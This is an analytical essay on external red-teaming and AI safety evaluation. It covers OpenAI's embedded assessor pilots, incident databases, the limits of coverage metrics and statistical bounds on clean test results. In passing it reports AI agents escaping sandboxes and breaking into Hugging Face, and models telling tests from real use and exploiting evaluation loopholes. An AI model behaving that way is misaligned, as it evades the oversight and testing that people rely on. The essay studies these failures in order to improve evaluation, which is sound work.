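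Apollo's pilot is the clearest example of testing by claim. Its team will assess the four claims about subversion in two stages and publish two reports, which will include the questions the team couldn't answer. OpenAI can't ask the team to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells the team something important and OpenAI declines to confirm it, the team can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

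METR has more freedom to choose its questions. It is limited to one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to, but it can set its own priorities, search the records and change its experiments as it learns more. This is fairly close to open-ended testing. For example, an evaluator who notices agents leaving one another odd messages could investigate them, even if nobody had made a claim about such messages.

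Choosing the largest run is reasonable because it is likely to produce some of the most capable models. However, METR can't follow a problem into another run, or learn from the largest one how agents behave when employees give them ordinary work. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which might fill part of the gap.

Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests, so it can ask whether OpenAI is looking for the right behaviour. Of all the pilots, this one deals most directly with what might be missing from a developer's list.

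Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises unusual openness about access. Transluce's staff can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. For example, if OpenAI refuses to share the transcripts from a manipulation test, readers will at least know not to rely on the findings about manipulation.

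Other evaluators could easily adopt this useful rule. It makes the limits of the work visible and gives a developer a reason to hesitate before refusing. But OpenAI can still refuse, and evaluators can't ask for a record they don't know exists.

A more worrying limit is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The Hugging Face incident involved internal models. If Transluce found the same tendency in one today, its unredacted report would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its public report would have to omit the finding.

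Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or directly to the committee.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but says the arrangement resembles contract work, which seems right. It may well make models safer, but it's a weaker form of outside scrutiny because the developer is also the main customer for the findings.

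All four pilots concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This focus is a natural response to the incidents, and it covers an area that outsiders had rarely been able to examine. It also limits how much the pilots help with other kinds of gaps in testing, such as emotional dependence, which OpenAI began to test for only after the GPT-4o update. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest to addressing that gap.

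### Is the scope too narrow?

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

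Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". This is a strong point, particularly for finding risks that no claim mentions. An engineer might remember that agents behaved strangely one weekend and that nobody wrote it up. An evaluator who can read only the records OpenAI selected for a claim is unlikely to discover this, and the engineer may be reluctant to raise it if the company has to join the conversation.

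In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. He may have reasons to be hard on a former employer, but anyone who reads the promise and the agreements can see the gap between them.

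OpenAI replied that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for testing important safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about things they have learned informally. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

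There are some good reasons to start with specific claims. Evaluators with six weeks and no particular question could easily waste most of that time, and wide access increases the risk that trade secrets will leak. These are reasons to give evaluators a main task, but evaluators should still be able to follow up what they find. METR's terms show that OpenAI can allow some of this freedom, at least within one training run.

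Charnock and colleagues propose shifting the burden of proof to the developer. It would have to give evaluators any extra information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. Assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a targeted investigation after a serious incident. The developer would publish its response, including which recommendations it intends to adopt.

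Under those terms, an evaluator worried about sandboxes in June could have pursued the concern then. She might still have missed the message board in July, but people who already knew OpenAI's systems could have started investigating immediately.

### Standards for outside auditors

Raila's point about standards is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions outside evaluators should work under, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. The Forum has also set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. OpenAI could fairly answer that these are evaluators' own proposals and that the industry hasn't agreed to them.

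A standard like AEF-1 can make evaluators' working conditions easier to compare, though it can't determine which risks they should examine. If Apollo, METR and Goodfire documented their conditions in the same way as Transluce, readers could see which evaluators were free to investigate something unexpected and which had to keep to an assigned question.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, had already proposed broader scrutiny. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would look at the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper describes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings.

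An audit of this kind could have covered OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring six months before the agents reached Hugging Face. It would also protect against a developer that makes only the claims it can easily support, because a standard can require practices that the developer never mentioned. However, the people who write the standard could also overlook a risk.

Some audits are becoming compulsory. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party every year to check their compliance with its rules. US law has long provided for onsite inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors don't need the company's invitation. By contrast, OpenAI's embedded assessors have only the access their agreements give them and need OpenAI's consent for more.

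## What records of real harm show about the lists

OpenAI began testing for sycophancy only after releasing a sycophantic model, and its agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still measuring how well they could hack. Public databases hold thousands of other cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so researchers can compare what testers look for with what goes wrong. The comparison is rough because published tests leave out companies' private testing and the databases miss most of the harm.

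### What published tests cover

For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected more than 200 safety evaluations from 2018 to 2023 and sorted them into six areas of risk. Of these, 95 dealt with offensive content or the misrepresentation of groups. Even those were narrow, since 23% measured bias by checking whether a model linked occupations with men or women. Few evaluations dealt with malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, or economic and environmental damage. Four tested audio and none tested video, although systems that could produce convincing voices already existed.

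Most of the evaluations also looked at a model's output in isolation. An earlier summary by Google DeepMind (2023) put the share at 85.6%, while 9.1% studied how people interact with a system and 5.3% studied its wider effects. The review covered only English publications up to December 2023, so it predates most of the tests described so far.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored how well each source reported on bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the source reported nothing on a subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the test. Developers averaged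 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

The method probably explains part of this gap. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, whereas the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies nearly always covered it.

The changes over time are better evidence. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and their reporting on bias also declined. An employee of one company blamed the political climate and said of bias, "it's something we downplay". The employee also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders can test for bias themselves, but they can't find out what a company pays its data workers. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned working conditions.

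Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people, and they scored developers on whether they reported a test, not on how good it was. They also left out subjects such as biosecurity, so a company could test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and still score badly.

Public benchmarks have almost the opposite gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by capability and propensity, based on a 22-entry version of the list in the EU's Code of Practice. Over 100,000 questions tested whether a model makes things up, but only 31 tested hacking and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research.

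This is less alarming than it sounds, because more than half of the questions came from MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions not designed to measure such things, and developers and government institutes test for them in other ways. But the study shows how easily a coverage figure can mislead. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the entries under the Code's four mandatory risks and found 88% coverage for harmful manipulation, far more than for any other, but they had counted questions about false facts and social bias as evidence on manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested manipulation itself. The 88% is also a sum of labels, so a question with two labels counts twice.

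Better scores don't guarantee less harm either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm it causes.

### What goes wrong

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 191 cases of misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common aims were to sway public opinion (27%), make money (21%) and commit fraud (18%). In one case, scammers faked an employee's co-workers on a video call and got the employee to transfer $25 million.

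In nearly nine cases out of ten, people exploited what the tools could already do, such as imitating a voice. The rest were attacks on the AI systems themselves, mostly demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks in the real world. They warn that many others may have gone unreported, which seems likely, since someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards has no reason to tell a journalist. Still, much red-teaming tries to break safeguards, and a fraudster who wants a cloned voice may not have to break any.

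The cases are old, and they exclude accidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) includes accidents and covers 499 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers read each report and assigned the incident up to two of 41 types of harm. Impersonation was the most common, with 108 incidents, followed by political manipulation with 95. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents.

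Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. A tester who acts as a user and asks what the chatbot might say to her would have trouble noticing harm to other people.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving minors and found that harm occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than alongside a defect in the model. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had not used the app themselves, so safeguards for its users would not have helped them. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. A more accurate detector would have helped, but so would a rule requiring someone to check the image before the police came.

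These findings need some caution. The study counts incidents and doesn't test any models. The coders' agreement on what had failed, before they discussed their disagreements, was only 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is about the minimum for even tentative conclusions. In 112 incidents, the reports didn't contain enough detail to classify the harm to the child.

### The EU's four risks against 499 incidents

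The incidents Li and colleagues collected can serve as a rough check on the EU's list of mandatory risks. The fit below is approximate because it is based on the type of harm, not the details of each case.

| Type of harm | Incidents | Does it fit a mandatory risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 | Harmful manipulation, if it targets a large population |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | Cyber offence, if the attack is large and sophisticated |
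| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | Sometimes, if it targets someone who makes high-stakes decisions |
| Loss of copyright or rights over one's likeness | 69 | No |
| Spreading false beliefs | 68 | Seldom, because most chatbot errors have no strategy behind them |
| Sexualisation | 46 | No |
| Flooding magazines, job portals and similar places with AI material | 26 | No |
| Death, injury or self-harm | 8 | Not by itself |

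If all political manipulation and cyberattacks count, at most 106 of the 499 incidents (21%) fit the lists. Including every impersonation raises the maximum to 214 (43%), but that is generous, because much impersonation is ordinary fraud or defamation. None of the harm types in the results corresponds to weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

Few of these incidents would fit two of the four risks. Faking a manager's voice to get into a company's network might count as both harmful manipulation and cyber offence. The Hugging Face break-in, which came too late for this dataset, fits both cyber offence and loss of control. Overlap is normal on a longer list. The researchers assigned 802 harms to the 499 incidents, at most two to each, so if every incident got at least one, 303 got two. A sexual deepfake would fit at least two entries in China's standard, pornography and privacy.

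A developer could test thoroughly for all four of the risks the EU chose and learn very little about most of the harm in these records. This doesn't show that the EU chose the wrong risks, because the Code is for the most advanced models and many of these incidents involved simple tools.

An incident can fit a listed category without resembling anything the company described or tested. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed in filings to the US financial regulator. It counted an incident as covered if the filing disclosed that type of risk, whether or not the description resembled what had happened. The paper notes that comparing the text itself would have produced fewer matches. Lists for testing have the same problem, because a company with "manipulation" on its list may have tested political advertisements but never a phone call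 impersonating someone's boss.

### How harm drops out of the record

In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD's software collects and classifies news stories, while people submit reports to the AI Incident Database and editors check them.

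Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six stages that a harm must pass to appear in a database. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and decide that it belongs there. Small differences at each stage add up. Suppose two harms are equally common, but one has a 90% chance of passing each stage and the other 50%:

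0.9⁶ ≈ 53%  0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The database would contain about 34 times as many cases of the first harm. Anyone who used it to set testers' priorities would have them spend nearly all their time on half of the problem.

Press attention is one reason for such differences. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the databases favour stories that are new, emotional or about a death. Mengesha and colleagues give the contrasting example of a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system. A list based on news would omit this case, though it would include many celebrity deepfakes.

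*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports that a current open model behaved harmfully when people wrote to it in languages other than English, and that English benchmarks missed this behaviour. If the incident databases also rely mostly on English-language news, they may miss it too.

Other harm goes unreported because somebody wants to hide it. Students don't announce that they cheated, and companies seldom publicise flaws they find during development. A list built from reported incidents would therefore lean towards misuse by strangers and away from mistakes inside AI companies.

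**Disputed causes** are harder to deal with. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm, and a lawsuit may be the only source. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack the activity logs and the details of the system and its tools that investigators need to work out why an agent did something. Jiao and colleagues' study also includes the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. They attribute the failure mainly to users' overreliance or to a design that made the chatbot seem misleadingly human. If they are right, grading one answer at a time is the wrong test, because no single message had to be dangerous. But they worked from press coverage, and testers will look for the wrong thing if a list names the wrong cause.

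**Double counting** can be severe. The OECD monitor's software groups stories about an event only if they appear within about four days of one another, so a death, the resulting lawsuit and its settlement can be counted as three incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they got 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined several databases without removing events that appeared in more than one. Testers who used such counts to choose what to test would favour the harms that stayed in the news longest.

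The same search of the AI Incident Database had a different problem, because an entry can describe one person or thousands. The estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

**Slow harms** hardly appear in the data Li and colleagues used, because both collections define an incident as a single event. Over-reliance and addiction have one incident each. OpenAI's figures imply that over a million people a week showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, so the two incidents don't indicate the size of the problem.

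**Rare harms** are missing from incident records mostly because they haven't happened. Red-teamers who built a list only from incidents would leave out biological weapons, and they would have had little reason to include agents escaping from a sandbox before the first escapes occurred.

Sorting incidents into existing categories makes it easy to see which listed risks have led to harm, but it is less useful for finding unlisted risks, because a sorter tends to put an unfamiliar harm in the nearest category. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), an AI tool has sorted the AI Incident Database's entries this way, using the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published frameworks. Li and colleagues read the reports themselves and had to add a category for magazines and other places that AI-written submissions had overwhelmed.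 Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, uses both incidents and experts' judgement to design tests. This seems the best approach, since experts can add dangers that haven't yet made the news.

### More harm, or just more use?

The number of incidents can rise because AI systems have become more dangerous or because more people use them. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these two causes for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

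| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the AI encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, total harm grew by about two thirds while the risk per conversation nearly halved. A developer could honestly report much better test results in a year when more people got a dangerous answer.

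The totals are probably too high because the researchers took the rate of bad answers from OpenAI's tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations, and applied it to every such conversation on every chatbot. Their model gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both were rising. The remaining 32% was inconclusive.

### What companies report about misuse

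AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the press, and several publish reports on it. In November 2025, Anthropic described disrupting what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' security analyses as growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. They also say there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams, blackmail and similar crimes are.

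The companies' numbers are a poor measure of trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in an index of incidents for insurers, warns that the figures depend on how much a company invests in detection. A company that doubles its investigations team may ban twice as many accounts even if misuse hasn't increased. The figures also include harm that the company prevented, and the criteria for reporting may change. Attackers don't report their failures, and Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the available data couldn't show whether the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks was rising or falling.

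Investigators also tend to look for what company policy forbids, so a misuse report can have the same gaps as the company's list of tests. The report is good evidence that a listed danger is real, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

### Getting outside findings back to developers

Laws now require some incident reports, but few will reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no duty to combine or publish the reports it receives. California's law and, from 2027, New York's cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and neither requires the reports to be made public.

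In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, including those that have not yet caused harm. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. At the time, many outsiders who found a flaw kept quiet for fear of legal trouble, or told only one company when several had the same problem. Many developers offered only an email address for reports, and their rewards for finding flaws often covered only security.

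Suppose a researcher discovers that a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Gujarati. Under the proposal:

1. She fills in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, ideally, says how often it occurs.
2. The developer promises not to sue her if she followed its rules for research, and may pay her.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center passes the report to other companies whose systems may have the same weakness.
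4. Each company checks its own model and fixes the flaw if necessary.

Each company could then add the prompts to its regular tests, so the finding would stay useful after the model is replaced. The weak point is the form's field for the policy that the flaw violates. A report about a harm that no policy mentions could look less urgent, although it may be the one the developer most needs to read. The form should let researchers answer "none", and the centre should review those reports first.

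The EU's Code of Practice, published four months later, includes measures close to two of these ideas: legal protection for evaluators and payment for people who find flaws. The coordination centre has made less visible progress. More than a year after the proposal, Mengesha and colleagues still had to build their estimates from news databases, surveys and figures that companies chose to publish.

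## Coverage and outcomes compared

People can judge external red-teaming by how much of a list it covers, or by what the system did and whom it harmed once it was in use. The seven cases differ in who wrote the list and how easily anyone can correct it.

| Case | Who chose the list? | Is it public? | What did testers examine? | What can change the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert red-teaming | OpenAI, with adjustments by testers | In outline | Dangerous skills, refusals and safeguards | OpenAI, for any campaign |
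| EU Code of Practice | Experts picked by the AI Office named four risks, and developers add others | The four are, but the additions mostly aren't | The most advanced models | A revision of the Code, or an incident that makes a developer update its own list |
| China's standard | TC260, with about 40 organisations | Yes, but the regulators' own questions are secret | Answers to a bank of questions | A new standard |
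| NIST's 2024 exercise | NIST | Yes, but the Arlington report isn't | Purpose-built applications online, commercial systems in Arlington | A new edition, perhaps after an election |
| US and British government testing | Officials | Much of it in Britain, only the main category in the US framework | Hacking ability, among other things | Officials, at any time |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | OpenAI described the tests after the harm | Quality, misuse and users' ratings, but not sycophancy | OpenAI added tests after the harm |
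| 2026 agent incidents | OpenAI at first, then OpenAI and its assessors | In outline | Hacking ability before, safety claims and safeguards since | Assessors can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides |

None of these lists came with an estimate of how much harm it left out. The people most exposed to the harm did not choose what went on any of the lists, although members of the public did some of NIST's testing.

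The public lists are also the slowest to change. The EU, China and NIST must formally revise theirs, whereas OpenAI or the US government can add a category quickly or drop one without telling anybody. A list that can change quickly suits a fast-changing technology as long as its owner wants to learn about problems, but a slow public list offers some protection if the owner doesn't.

### From high coverage to low risk

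A developer that announces high coverage usually hopes readers will conclude that its system is low-risk. That conclusion follows only if the capability list covers nearly all the harm that matters, each test is good at finding failures, the test conditions resemble real use, and a pass means that failures are rare.

The GPT-4o update shows that a list can omit a serious harm, even one the developer's staff have discussed. CSET (2025) explains why this is likely to keep happening. A company planning a red-teaming exercise is predicting how its model will affect the world, and those predictions determine who tests the model, which scenarios they get and what the company does with the results.

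CSET suggests that in some cases a developer could tightly restrict what a model may do, rather than list everything it mustn't do, and testers could look for anything outside those limits. This should work for a meal planner, but it wouldn't work for a general chatbot, because people are meant to be able to ask it anything.

### How close is a team to running out of discoveries?

Nobody can count the entries missing from a list, but testers can estimate how often they would still be surprised. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a red team has made 200 findings and sorted them by type, and 12 of the findings belong to types that came up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is:

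12 ÷ 200 = 6%

If one of the 200 findings were removed at random, there would be a 12 in 200 chance that it was the only one of its type, leaving no example of that type among the other 199. The next finding should be of a new type about as often, so the team could expect about three of another 50 findings to be of new types, or slightly fewer.

Coverage figures don't show this. Suppose another team also tested every category on the list and made 200 findings, but 90 of them were one-offs. The chance that its next finding would be a new type would be 45%, so it should keep testing, even though both teams would report 100% breadth.

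The estimate applies only to the same testers, working in the same way on the same system. A team of hackers could bring it to zero without noticing that lonely users become attached to a chatbot. It also depends on how the team sorts its findings. If everything is filed under "jailbreak", no type will appear only once, and a tester who submits ten versions of one weakness will make that type look well explored. The estimate does not measure severity either, so the next new type might be trivial or catastrophic.

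The estimate takes almost no work to calculate, and readers would learn more from it than from breadth alone. Outsiders can't calculate it for the 139 findings from Arlington without a breakdown of those findings by type.

### What software engineers learned about coverage

Even a complete capability list would be little use with weak tests. Software engineers have studied this problem for decades, usually defining coverage as the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. A test can't find a fault in code it never runs, so low coverage is bad, but engineers disagree about how reassuring high coverage should be.

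*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) was the largest study of the question at the time. The researchers took five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew 31,000 sets of between 3 and 3,000 tests at random from those the programmers had written. They used a tool to plant small errors in the code, for example by reversing a condition, and counted how many each set caught.

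Test sets with higher coverage usually caught more errors, but they also tended to contain more tests. When the researchers compared only sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and errors caught weakened. For the program Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 (where 1 is perfect) to roughly zero. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

For a database program called HSQLDB, the test sets with higher coverage caught a smaller share of the errors in the code they ran, because they included tests that ran a lot of code but caught few of its errors. Asking a model five questions in every category similarly gives breadth without depth.

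Stricter definitions of coverage added little, including one similar to the definition required for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised programmers to use coverage to find undertested parts of a program rather than treat a percentage as a target.

Holmes later co-wrote a reply to this kind of study, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argued that comparing random test sets of equal size is misleading. Programmers write tests to check something, and the number of tests follows from that. Since size and coverage rise together, it makes little sense to ask which one makes tests catch more faults. In the paper's study of 231 real faults, tests chosen to increase coverage were more likely to catch a fault than the same number chosen at random.

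They also found that when they cut sets of tests that had caught a fault down to what full coverage required, the smaller sets were much less likely to catch it. Some of the tests that added nothing to coverage had helped catch faults. A red team that stopped as soon as it had tested every category would lose tests like these.

Other results vary with the system. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites Kochhar and colleagues' study of two large real systems, where coverage correlated moderately with effectiveness in one and strongly in the other.

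Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for Java code with known bugs. When the models worked from a corrected version of the code, coverage helped predict which models' tests would catch bugs that a programmer might introduce later. Coverage was unreliable when the models worked from the buggy version and their tests had to expose a bug already in it.

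Testing a new AI model is more like testing software with only the buggy version to work from, because no developer has a flawless copy of the model for comparison. Coverage should be more useful for checking whether an old problem, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, has come back.

### How far the comparison holds

Code coverage can be measured because a program has a definite number of lines and a tool can count which ones ran. Coverage of a risk list is less well defined, because its writers choose how many entries it has and "tested" has no fixed meaning. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that even technical measures of coverage for neural networks differ from those for ordinary code, because the systems have very different characteristics.

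These differences probably make coverage of a risk list a weaker guide than code coverage. But a risk category such as "help with a cyberattack" is much closer to actual harm than a line of Java.

AI testers could also borrow the technique of planting errors. A developer could train a model to have a hidden flaw, give it to a red team and see whether the team finds it. If a team misses seven out of ten planted flaws, its clean report on the next model is weak evidence that the model has no flaws, however broad the team's coverage was.

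Before comparing coverage with outcomes, someone should check that the tests took place. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which people thought a check proved more than it did. In one, software passed its release checks even though some of them had never run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake.

### Tests that resemble real use

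CSET notes that most red-teaming exercises test a model by itself, whereas customers often use it inside an app that exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service. Some failures arise only when these parts interact. Tests of hacking ability have the same problem. Red-teamers can imitate an attacker's skill and habits, but if they have only the model, they can't find out how well the target's network would withstand an attack.

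Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

If a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, a longer capability list can't fix the problem. Each new category adds another good result but very little information about how the model behaves with customers.

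CSET suggests supplementing red-teaming with a limited release to a small group of users. The conditions would roughly match real use, but the group would have to be large to reveal rare problems.

### What a clean result rules out

Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, as CSET puts it, but not that there are none. Statisticians can be more precise when the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate p, and n independent, representative trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

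e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate might be zero in every row, but a developer needs three million trials without a failure to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

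A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Red-team attempts aren't a sample of this kind, because attackers choose the requests they think most likely to work. A system may therefore fail far more often under attack than in ordinary use. It may also fail less often, because ordinary users do things that no attacker thinks of. In NIST's pilot, the television application did worse in ordinary use than under attack.

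The attempts aren't independent either, since testers build on whatever has just worked and copy one another. Suppose that 3,000 failed attacks consist of 30 ideas, each tried in 100 slightly different wordings. If the wording makes no difference, the team has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. That bound applies only to ideas similar to the team's. Once the model is public, attackers will think of others and share the ones that work.

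A red team can therefore report that it failed to break the system and how hard it tried, but it can't estimate a failure rate from that. A developer that wants a rate should separately test a random sample of realistic conversations.

### The case for coverage anyway

Testers can measure coverage before anyone gets hurt, which they can't do with outcomes. A required list of categories also keeps them from spending all their time on whatever is easiest to attack. The list lets outsiders check whether a company tested each category, even if they disagree about how well.

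The software studies support using coverage as a warning. A category with no tests is a good reason to delay a release, but having tests in every category does little to justify going ahead. If a regulator or a company makes the coverage percentage a target, testers have a reason to write weak tests, which raise it as quickly as strong ones and take much less work.

### Judging by outcomes just as strictly

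Outcomes are an appealing measure because people care about them and because a harm counts even if nobody thought of it in advance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI audits, describes a tool Twitter introduced in 2020 that cropped pictures automatically. Users soon noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed this.

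A low number of past harms is weakest as evidence that an AI system is safe when the possible harm is catastrophic, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out how likely one was. If AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten years would pass without one 82% of the time. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, which is unrealistic when developers replace their models every few months.

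Near misses are more common than catastrophes and can give some warning, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but establishing their cause can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. The inquiry still left the cause largely unexplained. Someone who has followed a chatbot's bad advice is unlikely to be able to afford such an inquiry, and a company that pays for one has an interest in its findings.

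A good record can be just as hard to explain. If a model with strong hacking skills is on sale for a year and no hospital suffers a breach, the model's safeguards or the hospitals' security teams may have prevented one, or perhaps no criminal has tried yet.

Some harm also becomes apparent too late for the evidence to be useful. A user may become dependent on a chatbot over many months, and the company will probably have replaced the model by the time researchers have measured the effect.

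Incident records are biased to begin with, and a regulator who simply compares totals will punish the companies that monitor their products most closely.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Relying only on outcomes carries the second risk, because it in effect means waiting for that data.

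### Trials before the harm

Human uplift trials are a middle route, because they measure an outcome but can finish before the model's release.

Suppose researchers ask 200 novices to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Half are allowed to use the model, and the other half can use only an ordinary search engine. Ten of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 100 without it.

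The model seems to have doubled the success rate. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the model might have more than tripled the rate or made no difference. The researchers could truthfully report "no significant uplift", and many readers would take this as good news. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 beginners in each group, which is a lot of people to supervise in a laboratory.

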